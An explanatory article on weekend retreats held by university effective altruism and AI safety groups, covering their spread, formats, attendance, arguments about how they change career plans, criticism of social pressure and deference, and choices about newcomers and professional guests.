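# Weekend retreats run by university AI safety and effective altruism groups

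## What student retreats are and how they spread

University effective altruism and AI safety groups take their members on weekend trips, usually called retreats, for talks, career planning and private conversation. Organizers hope that some of the students who come will change their career plans. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. AI safety, one of the causes effective altruists work on, aims to prevent serious harm, including catastrophe, from advanced AI systems.

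Fifty students and 13 guests gathered at Bass Lake, California, a three-hour drive east of Berkeley, from 10 to 12 April 2026. It was the first West Coast EA retreat that its four organizers, including Aiden and Alex, knew of. They had expected about 30 people. Nineteen students came from Stanford, 16 from Berkeley, 9 from UCLA and one from Imperial College London. The organizers rented three houses close together and held the program in the largest. In each time slot, students could choose between an introductory talk and an advanced one. Guests held two formal debates of about an hour each, one on whether forecasting is useful and one on whether groups like these should put AI safety first. The audience voted for a winner and wrote down which ideas had persuaded them. Students used an app that the organizers had built for retreats to book one-on-ones, which are private conversations, often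 about career plans.

### The groups and what they want from members

At many British universities, the EA group is a students' union society. The Effective Altruism Society at the University of Bath offers a "fellowship", the term EA groups use for a course: weekly readings and discussions on Friday evenings, then a project, a celebration and a certificate. Most members of EA groups join through an introductory fellowship like this, which usually lasts six to ten weeks. EA Bristol, which is aimed at students who want their careers and free time to make a difference, offers mentorship and an eight-week program in which each student develops a research proposal.

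AI safety groups work in much the same way as effective altruism groups but use different readings. In the fall of 2022, the groups at Harvard and MIT went within three months from about 15 students reading papers together to about 130 enrolled in an introductory course. Kairos, which mentors people who run such groups, has supported organizers at more than 35 universities.

These groups mainly want their members to pursue careers in the field. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common career influence. They add that strong students sometimes go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. However, Chin and Rodskog wrote this to recruit founders for new groups, and a survey of people already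 in the field leaves out group members who never entered it.

Retreats usually come after the introductory course and before a job or research program. Many students drift away at that point. One organizer estimated that only 2 to 10 percent of those who start an introductory fellowship stay engaged. The organizers of a 2022 retreat for Midwestern universities had heard from members who saw no clear next step after the course, so they built the weekend around career planning and set aside time for students to start on their plans. Aiden and colleagues think that courses, reading and talks with organizers serve newcomers better, and that retreats suit people who already know some of the ideas. However, one organizer ran a four-day retreat as a substitute for the introductory course, with eight students, five of them new to EA.

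### Sizes and formats

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024), a nonprofit that advises and funds EA groups, defines a retreat as two or more days that members spend together on EA activities, typically outside the city. At minimum, it requires people in one place, with food. The Centre describes university retreats as small, with 15 to 25 people, and mostly open to everyone in the group. City and national retreats have 25 to 50 people or more, and organizers select attendees, who often have more experience, through formal applications.

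Actual events vary more. *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* (Farestvedt, 2024) covers 15 retreats that the Centre funded. University retreats had 7 to 45 attendees, with a median of 15, the bottom of the Centre's range. City and national retreats had 24 to 44, with a median of 29. Farestvedt was an intern at the Centre and updated its guidance page as part of the same project, so the study and the guidance are not independent. Neither has an obvious category for regional retreats like the one at Bass Lake, which bring together members from several universities. These are similar in size to national retreats, but most attendees are students.

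The Centre also distinguishes three formats. At an unconference, attendees propose and lead the sessions, which saves the organizers time and lets attendees practice public speaking. An objective-focused retreat follows one theme toward a goal, such as helping people who have just finished an introductory fellowship plan their careers. A casual retreat is for having fun and making friends.

A retreat can have a narrow objective, as did one that UCLA's EA group held over a weekend in 2022. According to McCline, one of its organizers, the 12 students who came already cared about AI safety and wanted to work out their own view of how soon very capable AI would arrive. They heard debates and presentations, then spent most of Saturday writing forecasting reports, alone or in teams. On Sunday they urged one another to apply for positions in AI safety or start a project.

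Other groups mix the formats. Nine people from the EA group at Bath went on a retreat from 2 to 5 June 2026, which their organizer describes in *Reflections on the EA Bath Retreat 2026*. They spent the first two days on career planning, criticism of EA, and the handover from the old committee to the new one. The last day was for leisure, and the group paid for it separately. Four of the 11 retreats that Farestvedt checked for a focused objective had one.

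### How the format spread

Groups copied retreats from one another, largely through written instructions. An early set of instructions came from the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, a national organization rather than a student group, which held an intensive weekend in March 2018. Twenty-five people attended from Friday evening to Sunday noon, half of them already active in the association.

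The Czech organizers borrowed a good deal from the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. On the first evening, attendees learned one of these techniques, "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for the underlying question whose answer would change both their minds. They practiced it the next day on walks in groups of three. The organizers also drew on Czech traditions of experiential education. The program included a pub quiz, improvised theater about explaining EA to someone who has misunderstood it, and the association's legally required annual general assembly. EA Bristol later borrowed most of the plan, and organizers at four Midwestern universities used it for a retreat of their own.

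Student group retreats developed in parallel and can be traced in the documents back to Cambridge. Alex Barry shared the Cambridge group's retreat notes with Yale, and Jessica McCurdy based her *Yale '18-'19 Retreat Handover Doc* on them. It draws on three retreats, in fall 2018, spring 2019 and fall 2019, each with about 18 people in a rented house, usually within 60 miles of campus. The first retreat lasted one night and the second lasted two. Several members found two nights too long and worried about their schoolwork, so the third lasted one night again. The document gives new organizers a countdown of tasks that starts two months ahead and includes details as small as reserving a camera for the group photo. Without such a document, each new committee would have to start again after the previous organizers graduated.

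Retreats for organizers also helped the practice spread. People who ran university groups in the UK met for one in December 2021, and *Uses of EA Retreats, Case Study UK Uni Organisers' Retreat Dec 2021* lists what seven of them, including its author, Luise, gained from it. One attendee went on to organize a retreat for a local group at the end of January. Another had become an organizer because of a retreat the previous August. Luise set out to list good outcomes, with a few criticisms, so the examples show one way retreats spread but not how many attendees contributed to it.

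By spring 2022, organizers could find plenty of help. In *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (2022), Trevor Levin urged groups to make retreats a top priority and pointed organizers to the Yale document, the Centre's resource pages, a guide from the Global Challenges Project, and a new organization called Canopy Retreats.

Leilani Bellamy, who also co-ran the EA group at UCLA, started Canopy, at first called EA Retreats, to plan and run events for other people. Canopy advised anyone with an idea for a retreat and provided staff to groups that had the money but not the time or the people. It accepted events with 5 to 50 participants. Bellamy thought 15 to 30 was the best size, because a larger gathering feels like a party and people no longer get to know everyone. Canopy planned to take on two or three retreats over the summer and at least two a month from September. It ran operations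 for the UCLA forecasting weekend and helped prepare a larger event, Future Forum, in the final weeks. UCLA's organizers announced monthly retreats starting in the fall, and the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups held two that semester, with 85 different attendees in total. The boom ended when funding contracted in late 2022. Canopy's website has since gone offline.

The Midwest retreat outlasted the boom. Organizers from Northwestern, Chicago, Michigan and Wisconsin–Madison held the first on 8–10 April 2022, using Yale's timeline and a schedule adapted from an earlier student retreat called "Next Steps". They planned for about 40 people, half promising new members and half guests, and canceled Sunday's program after two positive COVID tests. The fifth was held on 17–19 April 2026 in northwest Indiana, with 40 students and 9 professional guests. *Lessons from the Fifth Midwest Retreat* (2026),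 written by its organizers, attributes the retreat's success to experience and a well-defined template. A core team planned it, whereas a year earlier organizers from every school had shared the planning and struggled to coordinate.

Some people have been involved in both the early and the recent retreats. Matt Reardon, then an adviser at the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, led the career workshops at the first Midwest retreat. Four years later, Reardon advised the West Coast organizers and spoke in one of the debates at Bass Lake.

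National groups have also continued to hold retreats. French retreats have drawn more than 60 people, and Czech organizers were advertising a weekend retreat in November 2025. EA Indonesia held its first retreat in April 2025 with 22 participants, according to *EA Indonesia First Retreat* (2025). Organizers in Spain planned to use that account in preparing their own first retreat.

| Date | Host | People |
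|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Czech Association for Effective Altruism | 25 |
| Fall 2018, spring 2019, fall 2019 | Yale EA | about 18 at each |
| December 2021 | UK university group organizers | not published |
| April 2022 | Four Midwestern EA groups (first Midwest retreat) | about 40 planned |
| 2022 | UCLA EA (AI forecasting) | 12 |
| Fall 2022 | Harvard and MIT AI safety groups | 85 across two retreats |
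| April 2025 | EA Indonesia | 22 |
| 10–12 April 2026 | West Coast EA retreat | 63 |
| 17–19 April 2026 | Fifth Midwest retreat | 49 |
| June 2026 | EA Bath | 9 |

### The dispute over the word "retreat"

At the height of the boom, some organizers began to dislike the name "retreat". Rockwell (2022), in *Should we call them something other than retreats?*, gave three reasons. The word suggests opulence, as in "wellness retreat". It recalls religious retreats, which could strengthen the impression that EA is a cult. It also doesn't convey that people work at these events, and friends who heard that Rockwell was going on a retreat assumed it was a vacation.

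Commenters disagreed about whether to replace the word "retreat". One said that retreats were already among the things in EA that look most like a cult, and that changing the word would have almost no downside. Chris Leong thought people were overthinking it, and another reader pointed out that companies hold retreats too. Another argument for keeping the word was that "retreat" conveys a deliberate effort to build a community, unlike "workshop".

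"Summit" had the keenest supporters. One argued that students are too modest in their plans, and that a grander name would make them take the event and themselves more seriously. Others thought it too grand for a weekend with a student group. Those who preferred "workshop" noted that attendees come to work on their life plans. "Seminar" was considered briefly, until one participant objected that it also sounded religious, having confused it with "seminary", which is the same word in Spanish. The most practical suggestion was to name each event after what happens there, and to keep "retreat" for a few days of bonding in the countryside.

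Organizers have not settled on one name for these events. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, collects write-ups on a page titled *Workshops / Retreats / Summits*. Levin came to prefer "workshop" in 2023 because the events had enough subject matter to deserve the name. "Summit" is now also used for events without an overnight stay. *EA Summit* (Sargent, 2025) describes a one-day event for newcomers, professionals and students in Santiago, Chile, which 87 people attended. Both of the large American student weekends of April 2026 were called retreats. The worry about opulence is still present in the Centre for Effective Altruism's guidance, which advises organizers who can find only an expensive-looking venue to explain the choice to attendees.

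## Why a weekend away is expected to change career plans

Trevor Levin argued for student retreats in an April 2022 post and withdrew much of the argument sixteen months later. The post began with a story that Levin kept hearing from people at EA conferences. They had accepted the movement's reasoning about cause prioritization (deciding which problems most deserve one's effort) but carried on with their existing work until they went on a retreat and concluded that they should change their lives. Others had already planned a career that effective altruists would approve of, and came home wanting to work harder or on something more important.

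Levin inferred that retreats did far more than introductory courses or visiting speakers, and that university groups should perhaps prioritize them. But Levin heard these stories at EA conferences and similar places, where people who lost interest after a retreat were probably absent.

### Levin's argument

Most of what EA groups offer takes place in something like a classroom. Students are used to discussing ideas in classrooms without acting on them, so a student can finish an introductory course broadly agreeing with it and still apply for the same jobs as before.

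Levin also thought that high-achieving students choose careers largely according to who they believe they are. Suggesting a different career to such a student means questioning part of their identity, and better arguments may not help much. Levin had done the same, working out each next step from the self-description "public policy generalist". Letting go of that label had to feel safe before Levin could start from the aim of doing the most good and treat any particular career as a current best guess.

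A weekend away is supposed to make it easier for students to change career plans by giving them time to think, private conversations, and new friends who take the same ideas seriously. Levin expected many of them to arrive with a nagging sense that they should sort out their careers, but held back by inertia, the abstractness of the ideas, or a lack of like-minded friends. Levin thought a retreat would help them live by values they already held, so a change that might otherwise take months or years could happen in a day or two.

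Based on this argument, Levin recommends that newcomers make up less than half of the group and that everyone stay at least one night, preferably two. The retreat should take place when people aren't busy, ideally in the first weeks of the fall semester, when schedules are still in flux. Levin also recommends leaving plenty of time for walks in twos and threes, and choosing a house with a central room where people will end up talking. Places with a visible horizon are recommended too, because they seemed to help people reflect.

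A reader named Michael asked whether a series of one-on-ones on a scenic part of campus could provide most of a retreat's benefit. Levin thought they could not, even per hour of organizers' time, because walks on campus lack the sustained contact of a "self-contained social world". Michael had made many connections at retreats and conferences but had not become much more motivated or ambitious. Levin replied that retreats would not have that effect on everybody, and guessed that 5 to 10 percent of attendees make a major shift in priorities. One retreat had moved community building into Levin's own top two priorities, and a later event changed Levin's probable career from biosecurity to AI policy or building the EA movement.

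### Motivation, information and friendship

Levin's argument combines claims about motivation, information and friendship, and each leads to different expectations about who benefits and what organizers should do.

If retreats mainly motivate people, the students whose plans change most should be those who already agree, even if they learn little. The "Next Steps" retreat, whose schedule the Midwest organizers later adapted, was based largely on this idea. Its students came from Bryn Mawr, Haverford, Swarthmore and the University of Pennsylvania and had taken an introductory course. Akash Wasil, one of the organizers, wrote in *We Ran a "Next Steps" Retreat for Intro Fellows* that the main goal was for students to feel motivated and prepared to work on the most pressing problems. One talk, "Turning Beliefs into Actions", dealt with fear and imposter syndrome. Wasil guessed that 40 to 50 percent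 of the students were highly engaged and took the ideas seriously, and thought the retreat would have been considerably better with 80 or 90 percent.

Feedback on this point was mixed, and some students still felt underqualified or worried about career stability after the retreat. The organizer of the 2026 Bath retreat was disappointed with a talk on agency, risk-taking and habits, rating it 5 out of 10 for usefulness. In *Reflections on the EA Bath Retreat 2026*, the organizer concluded that telling people to be more agentic probably doesn't make them so. If retreats do motivate students, motivational talks may not be the reason.

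If retreats mainly inform people, newcomers should gain the most, and a reading list or a conference might work as well. Levin had seen retreats clear up misunderstandings that had persisted through most or all of an introductory course. A four-day retreat that one organizer ran in place of such a course is a partial test. It covered the fundamentals in a single day, from global health and animal welfare to the risks of AI. The organizer felt much closer to these students than to any earlier class and thought them more excited, but their feedback scores were much like those from an ordinary course. The comparison is weak because there were only eight students, all of whom had chosen a retreat over a course, but it suggests that how excited students seem to an organizer is a poor guide to what they gained.

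Experienced organizers now put less emphasis on talks. At the fifth Midwest retreat, the organizers scheduled talks in parallel to fit more in, and decided afterward that this had been "completely wrongheaded". According to *Lessons from the Fifth Midwest Retreat*, an extra talk adds little and is worth scheduling only if it is better than the one-on-ones and small discussions it would replace. Attendees can also learn from those conversations. Wasil found that meeting professionals made unusual careers seem attainable, and thought the introductory course gave students little sense of this.

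If friendship is what matters, staying the night should make a difference. AK, Alex and colleagues, who organized the Bass Lake retreat, list students commuting as a risk to avoid when choosing a venue in *We ran the first West Coast EA Retreat (a retrospective)* (2026). They explained to a reader that much of the value comes from spending long hours together and becoming friends, and that commuters would miss the evenings. The Centre for Effective Altruism goes further in its guide, saying that a lot of a retreat's value comes from simply bringing people together and feeding them.

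However, friendships do not necessarily lead to a change of career. After the 2018 Czech retreat, attendees knew an average of 9.6 effective altruists well enough to describe them in three sentences, up from 3.7 before it. The time they planned to spend on EA rose much less, from 11.8 to 13.8 hours a week, and the organizers measured these intentions at the end of the weekend, not the hours attendees later worked.

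*Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)* treats deeper connections as useful only insofar as they help people into high-impact careers, and its author knows of no success story from a retreat that a larger event could not have produced. One reply described a student who has just finished an introductory course and suffers from imposter syndrome. At a conference, the student meets useful people but doesn't dare to approach the senior ones, and never applies for anything. A retreat gives the student confidence but few leads. Attending both might change the student's career, although neither event would do so alone.

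If this is right, people who have been on a retreat should get more out of a conference. The commenter, who based the idea on about five anecdotes, proposed testing it by admitting a random selection of suitable applicants and combining the results of several retreats. The post's author liked the aim but worried the numbers would be too small. The commenter agreed, but thought suggestive evidence would be better than none.

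### An early doubt

In a 2018 comment on the Czech organizers' review, a reader named Dunja questioned whether retreats change what people do. Dunja argued that people who are enthusiastic about EA will contribute anyway, perhaps after reading about it online or hearing a single talk, and that a weekend will rarely win over those who are not. Dunja would have preferred intensive courses in skills a group lacks, such as gathering data or attracting members. Dunja had no data for this view and granted that the objection mattered less for a retreat meant to introduce people to one another.

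Richenda, another commenter, pointed to interviews with EA group organizers from 2017. Successful organizers often said that retreats and conferences had influenced them most in getting started, and had given them confidence that the work was worthwhile. These interviews were with people who went on to run groups, so they can't show how many others attended similar events and did nothing.

Other replies were about staying involved rather than joining. One person said they more or less forgot about EA when away from the community for long, and had discovered gaps in their thinking only by talking to others. They also wondered whether ordinary social evenings might achieve as much for less money. One of the Czech organizers argued that effective altruism is emotionally hard because it offers fewer immediate rewards than other charity, such as a child's smile, and that friends have to make up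 for this. Dunja conceded these were good points.

Dunja had divided people into the keen and the indifferent, but Levin's argument depends on there being many students in between, who are persuaded but have not acted. Ashley Lin may have been close to that position. In *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*, Lin describes taking an unimpressive introductory course and thinks a summer retreat a couple of months later may have prevented drifting away. A student like Lin might also have become involved again without a retreat, which is why the organizer who replied to Dunja wished for a randomized trial. Richenda thought a trial was the wrong way to study groups, because too many other things vary.

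### The objection about pressure

Dunja doubted that retreats change people much, but Dave, the best-known critic of student retreats in the movement's discussions, thought they change people too easily. He wrote *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) just after resigning as president of Columbia University's EA group and leaving the movement.

Three months after getting involved, Dave flew to San Francisco for an EA conference, followed by a retreat for people building longtermist groups. Longtermists give great weight to how present choices affect the distant future. At the retreat, everyone discussed unfamiliar ideas, and Dave felt lost and mostly nodded along. Dave knew not to be swayed too much by any single conversation, but almost everyone said that AI safety was the most important cause, and Dave went home believing it too. Other effective altruists responded warmly to the new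 view. Several months later, after rereading critical essays, Dave felt "duped". One of those essays, *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, argues that student groups trying to engage many newcomers undermine careful thinking and drive away some of the people the movement most needs.

Dave claims that retreats disable people's "epistemic immune system", the habits that normally protect them from bad arguments. He says people in an unfamiliar place are reluctant to stand out, so they keep their disagreements to themselves. They also hear confident claims about subjects they know little about, for five days in Dave's case, with no time to look up the counterarguments, so they can only trust the speakers. Checking afterward is harder because by then they have a strong impression that clever people believe these things. Dave also objected to friendships that seemed to depend on appearing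 impactful, and to the pressure to seem well informed.

The post treats retreats as part of a wider problem of deference. Every highly engaged effective altruist Dave knew had settled on AI safety, whether or not they had a background in AI, except for some who were already committed to animal welfare or trained in biology. Dave suspected that few had compared causes for themselves. Many probably relied on organizations such as 80,000 Hours but could not comfortably admit it, because the movement prizes independent judgment about causes. Organizers also had reasons not to question how people had chosen. When Dave asked one introductory class of five which problem was most pressing, two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. Dave steered the two who chose AI safety toward conferences and workshops and did not follow up with the other three.

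Dave later organized a retreat for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, all of them new to EA. They got on well, but none of them came to take EA seriously, and Dave felt like a failure despite knowing that conversion was not supposed to be the goal. This is some evidence that a weekend away is not enough to overwhelm people's judgment. Dave had been a newcomer among many people who already agreed with one another at the San Francisco retreat, whereas nearly everybody at the later one was new. Levin would have expected the later retreat to fail because too few people there already knew the ideas.

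Dave also acknowledged that people who become highly engaged may do so mainly because their outlook already fitted EA, in which case persuasion matters less than the post implies. Dunja made a similar point. Dave knew Columbia best and had learned about other groups from organizers at selective American universities, so the post can't show how common these problems are.

### Replies to the objection

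One person who had been on a retreat said Dave's description matched their own experience almost disconcertingly well, and that they had thought they were the only one. A student who helped restart another university's group reported similar pressure to favor AI safety, though not at a retreat.

Jessica, who leads the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, apologized to Dave, who had attended one of the Centre's summits. Jessica agreed that the effects of retreats vary widely but rejected the claim that they work mainly by weakening people's defenses. Jessica argued that most people can't set aside time in daily life to think about big ideas and how to act on them, and that retreats also let them meet others who have done so. Jessica's own first retreats were intense, and Jessica often felt out of place but still found them hugely valuable, partly because friends outside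 EA pushed back afterward on the ideas discussed there.

A former worker at the Center for Applied Rationality replied that the Center's workshops had deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make people more willing to change their minds. The commenter had always considered this risky, but acceptable because the staff taught ways of thinking and didn't argue for conclusions, even though many of them were convinced that catastrophic risks needed urgent work. The commenter became much more doubtful about continuing university recruiting in its current form after learning that student retreats used such an atmosphere to promote particular causes.

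Others thought Dave had mistaken agreement for deference. One commenter argued that undergraduates new to these questions can hardly do original research on them, so it is unsurprising that most read the existing arguments and reach the popular conclusion. Another asked whether anyone would demand a background in climate science from a student who prioritized climate change. A third thought two students out of five was poor evidence of groupthink, and suggested checking whether the students could explain their view in their own words. An organizer at the University of Waterloo, whose group supports projects and runs no introductory course, had seen none of the problems and suggested that only Columbia's group needed fixing.

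One commenter defended some pressure, arguing that many people could be content either living conventionally or acting on unusual ideas, but often need a push to move from one to the other. Many are later glad they were pushed, the commenter said, while others keep their new views only because the people around them share them. The commenter called this second outcome bad, but said it might still be good for the world if those people do useful work. Few defenders of retreats state this trade-off so plainly, and a student deciding whether to go would probably want to know about it.

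### Are these the same features?

Critics largely object to the features that supporters consider essential. Levin wanted people to stay overnight away from their ordinary surroundings, and Dave describes how hard it is to disagree in such a place. The organizer of the four-day retreat wrote of "manic retreat magic" and planned the program around a climax on the last night, when people are most open to new ideas but are also likely to be tired and least able to check anything.

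The composition of the group raises the same problem. In the version of the post now online, Levin asks for many attendees who are "already pretty knowledgeable about EA". According to an early comment, the post originally said that many should be "on board" with EA, and that at least a few should be moderately charismatic people for whom it matters in making decisions. Knowledgeable people may disagree, and a newcomer can learn from hearing them do so. But if everyone else in the house is on board, the newcomer has the same experience as Dave, in which each conversation seems to confirm the last even if everyone got the idea from the same few sources.

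The objection is weaker against Levin's claim about motivation. A student who spent a semester weighing the arguments and uses the weekend to decide what to do about them has had time to check them, unlike someone who adopts the belief at the retreat. Dave had taken an introductory course before going to San Francisco but still found the ideas there unfamiliar, so having taken a course doesn't reliably show which group a student is in.

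Both sides could agree on the need for time to think. Levin wanted long periods for reflection, and Dave complained of having none. A quieter program with hours for reading would partly satisfy both, but organizers don't always provide one. At Bass Lake, students sat through seven hours of talks with one half-hour break, and many were too tired by evening to participate fully in the social activities.

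### Levin's reversal

On 24 August 2023, the month Dave's post appeared, Levin wrote at the top of the 2022 post that it no longer reflected Levin's views, and listed four points.

Levin now thought the purpose of university groups was to encourage students to learn a great deal and become excellent at things the world needs, mostly by providing welcoming places on campus to work and talk. Levin drew on what had made Harvard's AI safety group successful and on Dave's criticism. According to the note on the post, Dave is right about the part that retreats play in the groups' problems. In a comment, Levin was more guarded and found "some merit" in the criticism.

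Second, retreats cost more than Levin had realized, so Levin thought an organizer should have a specific audience and a reason to expect the event to help it. Levin's example was an event where people who work on AI policy in Washington meet early-career people who are interested in the field but have never spent time there. Weekends for general bonding within a university group no longer seemed worth it to Levin. Third, Levin preferred the word "workshop".

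The fourth limited the retraction, because Levin still thought groups should consider retreats or workshops, depending on their capacity, their members' needs and how far they accept the arguments on each side. Levin left a lightly edited version of the post online in case it was useful.

Levin thus withdrew the advice to make retreats a top priority and the general-purpose model of a retreat, but not the explanation of how retreats change people. The four points are consistent with the claims that students accept ideas in classrooms without acting on them and that careers are tied to identity, and Levin cited no new data on what attendees went on to do. Someone could accept the entire 2022 explanation and still agree with Levin's 2023 view that an organizer's time is usually better spent on campus.

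### Safeguards

Organizers have tried several ways of making disagreement easier. The two debates at Bass Lake were moderated and timed. They replaced debates between students, which the organizers had found impractical with so many people. Two organizers drew on their experience of high school debate for the idea of having the audience vote and comment. AK and colleagues thought the debates showed students that there are usually thoughtful arguments on both sides, and that judging the debates helped newcomers understand how to compare causes.

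That is plausible, but they published neither the votes nor any measure of whether students changed their minds. They could easily have polled students on the question before and after each debate. The format doesn't give anyone time to read, but it does address one of Dave's worries, because a newcomer who sees two respected guests disagree in public learns that disagreement is allowed.

The Bath retreat opened with a "red teaming" session, in which members tried to find faults in EA. The organizer rated it 6 out of 10 for usefulness. It got everyone talking and brought out problems that the organizer considered real and hard to solve, such as the movement's gender imbalance, which can be intimidating. But the session replaced one-on-ones, and the organizer later thought this may have been a mistake. All nine people already knew one another, so they probably found it easier to speak up than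 a newcomer among strangers would. Whether the criticism affected anyone's plans is unknown.

At the four-day retreat, students named what they considered the greatest threat to humanity and then formed small groups with people who disagreed. They also discussed their main criticisms of EA in pairs, the day after covering the fundamentals. The Czech organizers taught double crux early to set a standard for the weekend, and believed this improved conversations. Some groups rated the practice walks among the highlights of the weekend, but for others the walks didn't work at all.

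Duncan Sabien, who once ran workshops for the Center for Applied Rationality, describes in *How To: A Workshop (or anything)* an opening session of three to four hours that explains the purpose of the event, the reasons for each part of it, and participants' freedom to skip sessions without being questioned. Sabien argues that organizers can't rely on informed consent unless participants have this information, and thinks it unethical to demand an unexpected commitment from people who have already arrived. Student organizers could apply the same rule by announcing beforehand that they will ask for career plans and by letting people decline.

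None of these organizers compared retreats with and without a safeguard, or tested afterward whether attendees could state the best argument against their own view. Jessica advises having other communities to go back to, but that is hard for organizers to arrange. It is easier with a student weekend than with a five-day event for people from far away, because everyone is back on campus by Monday, though a student whose closest friends are all in the group returns to the same people.

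## Who attends and how one-on-one conversations are arranged

Even groups that open their retreats to all members usually try to influence who comes. Yale's organizers looked for the 20 people on campus who best understood EA and were most likely to stay active in the group that semester. They had once let very new people come, and spent time and money on someone who never attended another event. They write in *Yale ‘18-’19 Retreat Handover Doc* that new people also tend to lower the quality of discussions, and suggest that these students take a workshop on basic concepts first. They also preferred each attendee to know someone else there, but not everyone.

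Levin wanted less than half of a retreat's attendees to be newcomers, meaning people who had neither finished an introductory syllabus nor explored the ideas in depth on their own. The organizers of the first Midwest retreat in 2022 originally planned to invite only promising new members. About halfway through planning, on the advice of more experienced organizers, they decided to give half of the roughly 40 places to people who were already highly engaged, including student organizers from elsewhere and working professionals. The other half went to members who had recently finished a course, about five from each of the four universities.

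The Midwest organizers later disagreed about whether they had set the right bar for attending. Some thought more engaged members would have made the weekend more valuable. But a higher bar would have meant fewer people, and might have excluded newer members who could have become committed effective altruists through the retreat. The organizers also noted that racial and gender diversity was low.

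### Should newcomers come?

The organizers of the Bass Lake retreat tried hard to attract as many people as possible, which Aiden and colleagues now consider a mistake. Every student had at least a cursory understanding of EA, but the organizers concluded that even one person who knew very little could make talks and one-on-ones worse for others. They recommend a fairly high bar for admission, enforced by an application and an interview, or by interviews with several organizers.

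The organizers of the fifth Midwest retreat, held a week later, thought it had fewer such newcomers than the Bass Lake retreat. It also drew slightly fewer students than the year before, partly because they had publicized it poorly, and they wondered whether less publicity had some advantages.

One commenter was surprised by the idea of interviews. They had been to more retreats than they could count, all outside the United States, and had never been interviewed. They thought getting new people involved and enthusiastic was worth much more than slightly better networking for people already heavily involved in EA.

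An organizer replied that introductory activities on campus can reach more newcomers without lowering the level of conversation at a retreat, and that people who already know the ideas have few other chances to get to know one another so well. But the organizer did not want every retreat to filter out newcomers. They compared the choice to the one between EA Global conferences, which have a high bar for admission, and EAGx conferences, which have a lower one.

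At the 15 retreats Farestvedt studied, all funded by the Centre for Effective Altruism, newer members and first-time attendees generally reported gaining more than experienced members, because experienced members had already made many of the connections a retreat offers. But newcomers gained partly by meeting those experienced members. Repeat attendees could still benefit a good deal from a retreat with a narrow purpose, such as making progress on career plans. The evidence comes from 15 interviews and from surveys that each group designed for itself, so it can suggest who tends to benefit more, but not what proportion of newcomers is best.

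The commenter and the organizer may also have had different kinds of groups in mind. A university group that runs an introductory course every semester can send newcomers there instead of to a retreat, but a national group whose members live far apart may not have that option. Farestvedt notes that retreats can be one of the main times such members meet.

Organizers also have to decide whether they would rather admit some unsuitable people or turn away some suitable ones. Aiden and colleagues want to admit very few unsuitable people. The organizers of the "Next Steps" retreat also wished they had been more selective, but in *We Ran a “Next Steps” Retreat for Intro Fellows* they worry about turning away students who would have taken the ideas seriously. Organizers find out that they admitted someone unsuitable during the weekend and from the feedback forms. They almost never find out that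 they turned away someone suitable, because rejected applicants don't fill in the forms. Experience will therefore tend to make organizers stricter, whether or not that is justified.

Screening applicants takes time. Interviewing 50 of them for 20 minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. The organizers of a 2018 weekend in London used a form to exclude people unfamiliar with EA, and one of them later decided that this had not been worth the considerable effort.

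Another reason for caution about newcomers is that they can't leave a retreat as easily as a weekly course if they lose interest. They may be stuck in a house with people who are still interested. For this reason, the organizer who ran a four-day retreat in place of an introductory course thought students should know more about EA before signing up for a retreat than for a course, even though the retreat was for beginners.

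That organizer also had trouble filling the places. Of 21 students who completed the group's general application, four expressed interest in the retreat and two made it their first choice. About half of those who received a personal invitation accepted. The organizer found that professional guests, a polished web page and an air of exclusivity attracted sign-ups, and advised making invited students feel special. The advice may well work, but anyone who shares Dave's worries about social pressure will probably dislike it.

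In that organizer's experience, students who had to apply or were personally invited are also less likely to drop out. Dropouts are common otherwise. Levin described one spring retreat with 50 registrations and about 32 attendees. In London, 57 people filled in the form but only 14 of them came, partly because the organizers could not confirm the venue until two weeks beforehand. Most of the other attendees had received late personal invitations or came with someone who had.

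### Professional guests

Levin recommended about one professional for every ten attendees, unless the organizers were very short of time, and thought it was fine for guests to come for only a few hours. Students can model their careers on these guests and meet other people in the field through them. However, inviting professionals makes a retreat slower to plan, and organizers feel that more is at stake. The two large student retreats of April 2026 both had a higher proportion of guests, roughly one for every five people.

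Location can affect how easily organizers recruit guests. The Bass Lake organizers found it fairly easy to recruit accomplished people from Berkeley and San Francisco, but realized after talking to their Midwestern counterparts that this might be harder in other regions. The Midwest organizers spent months contacting possible guests and were happy with the result, but they failed to find anyone who worked in global health and development. Their retreat coincided with the Spring Meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, though the organizers thought they could still have contacted more people.

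The "Next Steps" retreat had a similar gap. Two of its four professionals were pursuing careers in policy and two in movement building. The organizers would have liked someone from AI safety, someone from biosecurity and a global priorities researcher, though they admitted that this mix is hard to get.

The Centre for Effective Altruism thinks outside speakers can have a significant effect, especially if they have high-impact jobs, are local role models, or are former group members who went on to successful careers. Aiden and colleagues advise choosing guests who will improve the atmosphere over those who are famous or influential. A friendly former member with two years' experience may help a nervous sophomore more than the head of an organization would.

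Mid-career professionals and younger attendees mixed at a career retreat held by EA Philippines, although the organizers had expected to seat them at separate tables. Cendana, who helped run the retreat, was glad they mixed. Some of the professionals gave talks or sat on panels, and the younger attendees asked them for more specific advice at lunch, in one-on-ones and in the evenings. To help people get to know one another, one frequent retreat-goer recommends sending everyone a list of attendees' names and photos beforehand and leaving printed copies in the common areas.

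### What a student and a professional want from each other

On campus, a one-on-one is usually a private meeting between a member and a group organizer. *One on ones*, a page of advice for organizers, lists uses such as welcoming new members, discussing careers or donations, and responding to concerns. At a retreat, students can have these conversations with professionals and members of other groups. This matters for students from small groups, who may otherwise hear about the whole movement from one or two people.

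The most detailed advice on how to use one-on-one meetings comes from conferences. In the discussion *Advice for getting the most out of one on ones*, one conference-goer who mainly wanted to clarify career plans described booking about 70 percent of meetings with people connected to existing interests or projects and about 20 percent with peers who shared personal interests. The remaining 10 percent were with people in unfamiliar fields who might change the conference-goer's mind about a cause or career.

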